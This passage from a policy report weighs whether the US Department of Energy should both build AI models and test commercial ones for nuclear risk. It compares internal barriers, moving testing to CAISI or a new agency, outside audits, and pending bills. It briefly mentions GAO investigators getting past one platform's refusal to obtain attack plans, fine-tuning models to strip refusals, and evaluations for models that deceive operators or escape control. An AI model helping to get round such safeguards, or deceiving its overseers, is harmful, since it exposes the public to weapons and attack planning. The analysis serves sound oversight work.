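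CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) anonymously that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could tone down findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. If the account is right, CAISI now has a problem similar to the NNSA's, because political officials are close to its results and there is nothing published to compare them with.

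### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead an AI task force that he calls the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Other members include Vice President Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Press reports don't list Wright, but their lists may be incomplete.

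The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, the task force agreed to commission a report on risks, to be written by the president's council of science advisers. The council's members include David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI adviser. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists three subjects for the report: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use applications", and "model control and accountability". The list doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though they could come under dual use because reactors and bombs rely on the same physics.

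The change most likely to affect the NNSA is a reporting system for AI companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the task force, will build it to give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require companies to report such incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If someone found a jailbreak that made a model discuss weapon design, the company's report would go to the Pentagon's system, and the NNSA would need quick access to it. The task force hasn't said whether the NNSA will have that access.

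The task force has not yet announced any change to who tests models for nuclear risk, or any rule for agencies that both build and evaluate AI. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan. In November the Justice Department set up its own unit to work with Clayton, but the unit focuses on misuse of American AI by foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

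## Whether the testing should be moved or walled off

DOE could go on testing companies' AI models as it does now, accept written limits on how its testers work, or have the testing moved to another body. Several bills in Congress would move it toward one or another of these options, but none directly addresses the fact that DOE also builds AI.

### Reasons to keep both roles in the department

The main reason to leave the testing with DOE is that hardly anyone else can tell whether a model's answer about warhead design is right.

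A weapons designer from Livermore could use her expertise to test models at another agency. DOE staff aren't the only people who may see Restricted Data, since Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff and GAO auditors can also get the clearances. A new tester would still need DOE's records and secure computers, so the department would have to be involved somehow. That is a good argument for using the laboratories' staff, but a weaker one for putting the Secretary of Energy in charge of what they report.

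Testers also need computing and experience with models. In 2024 Senator Joe Manchin proposed a bill that would have given DOE a large AI programme and the job of evaluating AI risks, but Congress never passed it. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* cite the laboratories' large scientific staff and the NNSA's classified computers. The bill would have cost $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to *Department of Energy AI Act*, its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills.

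The need for skill is probably growing. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), "As the models get more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them." Even some critics of the government's current testing want the laboratories to build and test together. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says DOE's laboratories should develop AI systems for critical infrastructure and then test them with the infrastructure's owners, who will adopt such systems widely only if they trust them.

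Testing takes much less computing than building, though. Running a finished model uses a tiny fraction of the computing that trained it, and fine-tuning it to remove its refusals doesn't use much more. CAISI and its British counterpart have tested frontier models without building any of their own. A laboratory could also keep a small team that trains models only to learn how to test them, which would give testers the building experience they need without relying on a department that wants particular models to succeed.

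The NNSA's findings bind nobody today, so defenders of the present arrangement can also say that the conflict does little harm. But a company could still decide against adding a safeguard because of a reassuring report.

DOE's findings may come to determine whether a model can be released. The Commerce Department already forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a law that would let the government block models and would place a duty of care on AI companies. If officials could use a nuclear finding to stop a release, a softened finding could let a dangerous model out, and an exaggerated one could badly hurt a company the White House dislikes. DOE would then be much closer to the position the Atomic Energy Commission was in.

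### Reasons to separate them

A tester that depends on the companies it tests may go easy on them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will want to keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). DOE has more to lose than METR because Genesis relies on the companies' donations.

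The reply is that Congress pays the NNSA's testers, the donations go to a different part of the department, and nobody has shown that a result was softened. A move also wouldn't solve the problem Saurous described. Auditors feel pressure because companies can stop inviting them, and companies could also stop inviting CAISI or a new agency as long as testing is voluntary. A legal duty to take part would remove that pressure wherever the testers worked. In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released an expert panel's recommendations, which include a milder remedy in which state officials would assign auditors to companies and the state could withdraw an auditor's licence for lack of independence. That works where there are several auditors to choose from, but there is only one for warhead questions.

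Another complaint is that the testing is secret. Brundage et al. (2026) found that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. A claim that the NNSA has tested a model is one of the hardest to judge, but any competent tester would have to classify the same answers. The secrecy is a reason to let more people with clearances read the findings, whether or not DOE does the testing.

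The hardest complaint to answer is that no independent body has a clear duty to test the department's own models. Wright could order such tests, but his department wants the models to succeed. The problem goes beyond DOE. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that countries are putting AI into nuclear systems without the safety frameworks to manage it, and calls for new reviews in every nuclear-armed country.

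Moving the tests of commercial models would do nothing about this unless the new tester also had the right to examine DOE's models. Congress left out that kind of right when it split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and it could easily do so again.

### Expertise against candour

Much of the disagreement is about how to trade a tester's ability to recognise danger against its willingness to report it. If d is the chance that a tester recognises a dangerous model, and r is the chance that the finding then reaches the people who need it without anyone softening it, the chance of a clear warning is d × r.

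Suppose DOE's testers would recognise 90 per cent of dangerous models, and four in five of those findings would get through intact. A new agency might pass on 98 per cent of its findings but, with fewer weapons designers, recognise only 60 per cent of the dangerous models. Then

DOE: 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

New agency: 0.60 × 0.98 ≈ 0.59

The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. With this gap in expertise, the new agency would give more warnings than DOE only if DOE softened more than about a third of its findings. If the agency could borrow enough designers to recognise 75 per cent of dangerous models, it would warn slightly more often than DOE, at a rate of about 0.74.

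A third option is to leave the testing at DOE and have someone with a clearance check it. If the reviewer corrected half of the softened findings, r would rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and the chance of a clear warning to 0.81, higher than under either version of the new agency. This estimate is crude because it ignores DOE's own models and the possibility that a correction comes too late. Still, it gives some reason to prefer changes that improve candour without losing the designers.

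### A written barrier inside the department

The cheapest change would be a rule that keeps the testers apart from the NNSA's AI builders. A useful version would probably need at least four parts:

1. Nobody may test commercial models while working on Chandler or Genesis-Science-1 or advising an AI developer, and people who change jobs have to wait before starting the other kind of work.
2. Test questions and answers stay in their own compartment, and nobody may train a model on them.
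3. The testers send their written findings to the company and to a cleared official outside the NNSA on the same day as to the administrator.
4. Anyone who changes the wording of a finding signs the change and gives a reason.

The first two parts would stop a laboratory from turning a confidential test into training data, and would make it less likely that a scientist passes knowledge of one company's weaknesses to another. The other two would make it riskier to soften the testers' findings. In the hypothetical case of the three helpful answers, an official who called the model "similar" to its predecessor would know that someone outside had the testers' own words.

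Separating testers from builders would leave fewer designers to work on Chandler. Suppose the laboratories have 20 designers who are also good at testing models, and the NNSA wants eight of them testing at any time, for two years each. If they then had to wait two years before working on Chandler, eight would be testing and another eight waiting, so 16 of the 20 would be unavailable. A six-month wait would reduce that to about ten. The NNSA could also let builders help with the technical part, such as fine-tuning a company's model to remove its refusals, and have them leave before the testers type in any classified questions.

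Williams could issue such a rule for the NNSA without a new law, which makes it the quickest option by far. But he and Wright would still be in charge of the people on both sides of the barrier, as the Atomic Energy Commission's members were, and whoever writes a rule can usually waive it. A barrier also wouldn't have protected the testing of Claude from the president's order to stop using Anthropic's products. The NNSA would have to publish at least an outline of the rule, since a secret barrier wouldn't reassure companies or the public.

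### Moving the lead to CAISI

Another option is to make CAISI responsible for testing AI models for nuclear risks and lend it weapons scientists. CAISI would make the agreements with companies and sign the reports. The scientists would work for CAISI for a year or two, probably still on classified machines at the laboratories because those are the ones that can hold the questions.

If the testing moved out of the department, officials who run AI projects with the companies whose models are tested would no longer control the test report. A developer would also deal with one government tester instead of two.

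CAISI can't currently afford to borrow 15 scientists. If each cost $400,000 a year, including security and travel, they would take $6 million of its $10 million budget. The scientists would also know they were returning to their labs, and a designer whose next promotion depends on managers at Los Alamos may be as reluctant to embarrass Los Alamos as she was before she left.

CAISI is also closer to Genesis than it looks. In August 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a memorandum with DOE's Office of Science to advance AI work under the mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This tie is much weaker than the NNSA's, since CAISI has no equivalent of Chandler. The informal reporting to a White House office seems more worrying, because the Anthropic dispute began with the president.

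In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills that would give the Commerce Department far more power than CAISI has now. Each would create a new regulator in the department that could set up evaluations and block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test | Other main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Safety standards; limits on how fast a company's models improve |
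| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A licence that developers need before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Jacobs and Maloy also sponsored the ATOMIC Act, which would have the national laboratories test models for nuclear risk, so they evidently don't see the two approaches as rivals. Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, and that its worst fault is the 18-month delay before most of it would take effect.

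None of these bills obviously solves the nuclear problem. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary would license verification organisations, and each of the largest developers would have to hire one (Rep. Trahan's office, *Frontier Act section by section*, 2026). The organisation would see the developer's unredacted material, but that access wouldn't by itself include Restricted Data. Without weapons designers, it couldn't assess answers about warheads, so that work would most likely return to the NNSA. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be government staff, so the laboratories could lend them people more easily. Under any of the three bills, the government could use the NNSA's findings to block a model, so the department's dual role as builder and evaluator would matter more than it does now.

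### A separate agency

Congress could instead create an independent agency with its own budget, its own cleared staff and a head with no role in building AI. Only this option would take both the testing and the testers out of the builders' chain of command. If the law also required the agency to examine DOE's models, it would have a duty to test Chandler and Genesis-Science-1, which no one has now.

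Moving the testing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is also the slowest and most expensive option. The commission could take over an existing staff, but the people who test models for nuclear risk are presumably a small group, most of them laboratory contractors who may not want to leave. Designers who did leave would gradually lose touch with current weapons work, so the commission would have to keep recruiting or borrowing people from the laboratories. It would also need its own secure computers or have to use DOE's.

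The president has also resisted anything that might hold back the industry, and could veto a bill. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. They would need four more votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate, 11 more than they would have, and 290 in the House, up to 40 more. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that an override would be much harder. He also suggests using bills that Congress has to pass anyway. The yearly defence authorisation act already contains many rules for the NNSA, so it would be the natural place for a written barrier or a duty to report, but it seems less likely to be used to create a whole new agency.

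Making the testing agency formally independent might not be enough. If the president could dismiss its head at will, the agency could have stopped testing Claude in February 2026 as quickly as the NNSA apparently did.

### Cleared outside review

The remaining option is to leave the testing where it is and let people outside the department review it regularly. The GAO showed in 2026 that Congress's auditors can run tests as well as review files. Its investigators tested four commercial AI platforms between December 2025 and October 2026, according to Mediafax's *Patru platforme de inteligență artificială au generat planuri pentru atacuri teroriste*, a Romanian report that draws on CBS News. In less than 12 hours, the platforms had produced plans for attacks with explosives in American cities or on parts of the power grid. One platform refused at first, but the investigators got around its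 safeguards.

The GAO then consulted experts and visited the places in the plans to check the details, and found some errors, including roads in the wrong position. The GAO published a 61-page report with replies from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Google objected that the tests used older models, and Anthropic said it couldn't verify the results. Outsiders can therefore read both the finding and the objections, which they can't do with anything the NNSA has found.

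The GAO couldn't repeat this for warheads, because its staff would need a designer to mark the answers and couldn't publish them. It could examine how the NNSA does the work. Suppose the agency tests 12 models a year and the auditors choose three at random, then read everything from the first question to the final summary. Each softened result would have a 1 in 4 chance of falling in the sample. If someone softened one result a year for three years, the chance that the auditors read at least one of them would be

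1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

Officials might be less likely to soften results if they didn't know in advance which ones the auditors would choose. The auditors could then publish a sentence or two on, for example, how many cases they had read and whether any summary differed in substance from the testers' notes. That would cost a few salaries and reveal no weapons information.

This kind of review happens afterward, when the model may have been public for months. Reviewing results before release would leave testers less time with the model, and Rosen and O'Brien's colleague Theo Bearman notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach conclusions in the short periods companies allow them. The reviewers would also need weapons advice from someone who doesn't work for the people they are checking, and retired designers are the obvious candidates. Joe O'Brien recommends a reserve corps of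 AI security specialists who already have clearances and could help in an emergency, and a similar corps might work for weapons designers.

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, has proposed standing outside review for cyber tests. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director helps set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and also decides which models meet it, so no outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. She wants the Defense Department to appoint some of its own federally funded research and development centers as assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when independent assessors check a cloud service for government use.

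Liu argues that these centres have no stake in the outcome because their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for funding. They already have Defense Department contracts and secure facilities, which should keep the extra cost manageable.

The objection applies at least as well to the NNSA, which writes the nuclear questions, marks the answers and reports the result. The remedy fits less well, partly because none of the centres she names designs warheads. DOE's weapons laboratories are also FFRDCs, and that status hasn't freed them from their sponsor's interest in AI. The Defense Department has interests of its own, because it buys frontier models and spent much of 2026 fighting Anthropic in court. As it stands, her proposal wouldn't change DOE's dual role. A mixed panel of retired designers and experts from a Defense-sponsored centre would ease the problem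 more than either group alone.

Congress would also have to decide who receives the reports. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supports and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, says "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The armed services committees already oversee the NNSA and have access to its classified information, so they could start sooner than a new committee. The Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, Hashim and colleagues report, but no one has announced a similar deadline for the government's own testers.

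### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would instead give DOE a much larger role. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced on September 29, 2025, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation programme within 90 days. The programme would cover every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Besides nuclear risk, it would look for models that deceive their operators or escape control, threats to infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties and the labour market.

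Developers would have to take part and, on request, give DOE their code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says the bill would put "pre-market approvals" in an energy agency, and expects objections from people who would prefer an independent commission. The bill doesn't go quite that far. A developer would have to participate and give DOE what it asks for, but its model wouldn't have to pass, so a company could legally release a model that had done badly. *Review* (2025), a post on the commentator's blog Chemical Facility Security News, makes a similar point but argues that the penalties would make the bill a regulatory scheme in practice, and that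 the scheme would certainly grow.

Parts of the bill would ease the problems of the dual role. Companies couldn't refuse to take part, so testers would have no reason to appease them. Each company would get a formal report, and Congress would get a yearly analysis of the results. The Secretary would also have to arrange independent assessments and "blind model evaluations", though only "to the extent feasible". The bill doesn't define these, but in a blind evaluation the people marking the answers presumably wouldn't know whose model had written them. That would prevent them from favouring a donor, although a model's style might reveal whose it is.

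Other parts of the bill would deepen the conflict, and they seem to matter more. DOE would hold the weights and training data of every leading American developer while building models of its own, and the bill does not specify what else the department may do with them. The bill provides no new money, so the programme would compete with Genesis and the department's other work for the same budget. The Secretary would also advise Congress on whether a new office or agency should take over the testing permanently, and so on whether his own department should give up some of its power.

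The bill would probably miss DOE's open model as well. A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. If Genesis-Science-1 had 13 billion active parameters, like the largest model in Arcee's 2025 line, it would cross the threshold only after about

10²⁶ / (6 × 13 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens

or 1,300 trillion. The biggest training sets that developers have described are in the tens of trillions. So DOE would be testing everyone's large models and have no duty under the bill to test the smaller one it is helping to release.

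LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the day it was introduced, when it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released her own framework in October, which includes a federal role in testing. With Democrats taking over the Senate, her view of where testing belongs may count for more than Hawley's.

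### Letting the laboratories set the levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper that the news outlet NOTUS linked to in a newsletter on November 17, sets out a different division of labour. It names no author or organisation, so its political support is hard to judge.

DOE's laboratories would work with NIST and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would base the levels on DOE's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Separate teams of federal examiners would then work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check that the safeguards matched the risk.

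Having the laboratories help write the standard while other people apply it to particular companies would ease the problem of the dual role. It would also meet Liu's objection to the NSA's double job. A laboratory could still tilt the standard towards the kind of model it likes to use, but that would be much harder than softening one secret result, because the standard would be published, would apply to every company, and would be written with several other agencies.

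To decide whether a model had reached the nuclear level, the examiners would still need someone to mark its answers about warheads. The paper doesn't assign the examiners to any department. If they worked for the NNSA, most of the benefit would disappear, and if they worked elsewhere, they would have to borrow its warhead designers.

The paper also calls for independent testing of AI before the military or intelligence agencies use it in high-risk missions. That could cover Chandler if read broadly. Genesis-Science-1 would probably not be covered, because the examiners would go only to companies developing the most advanced models, and Arcee isn't one of them.
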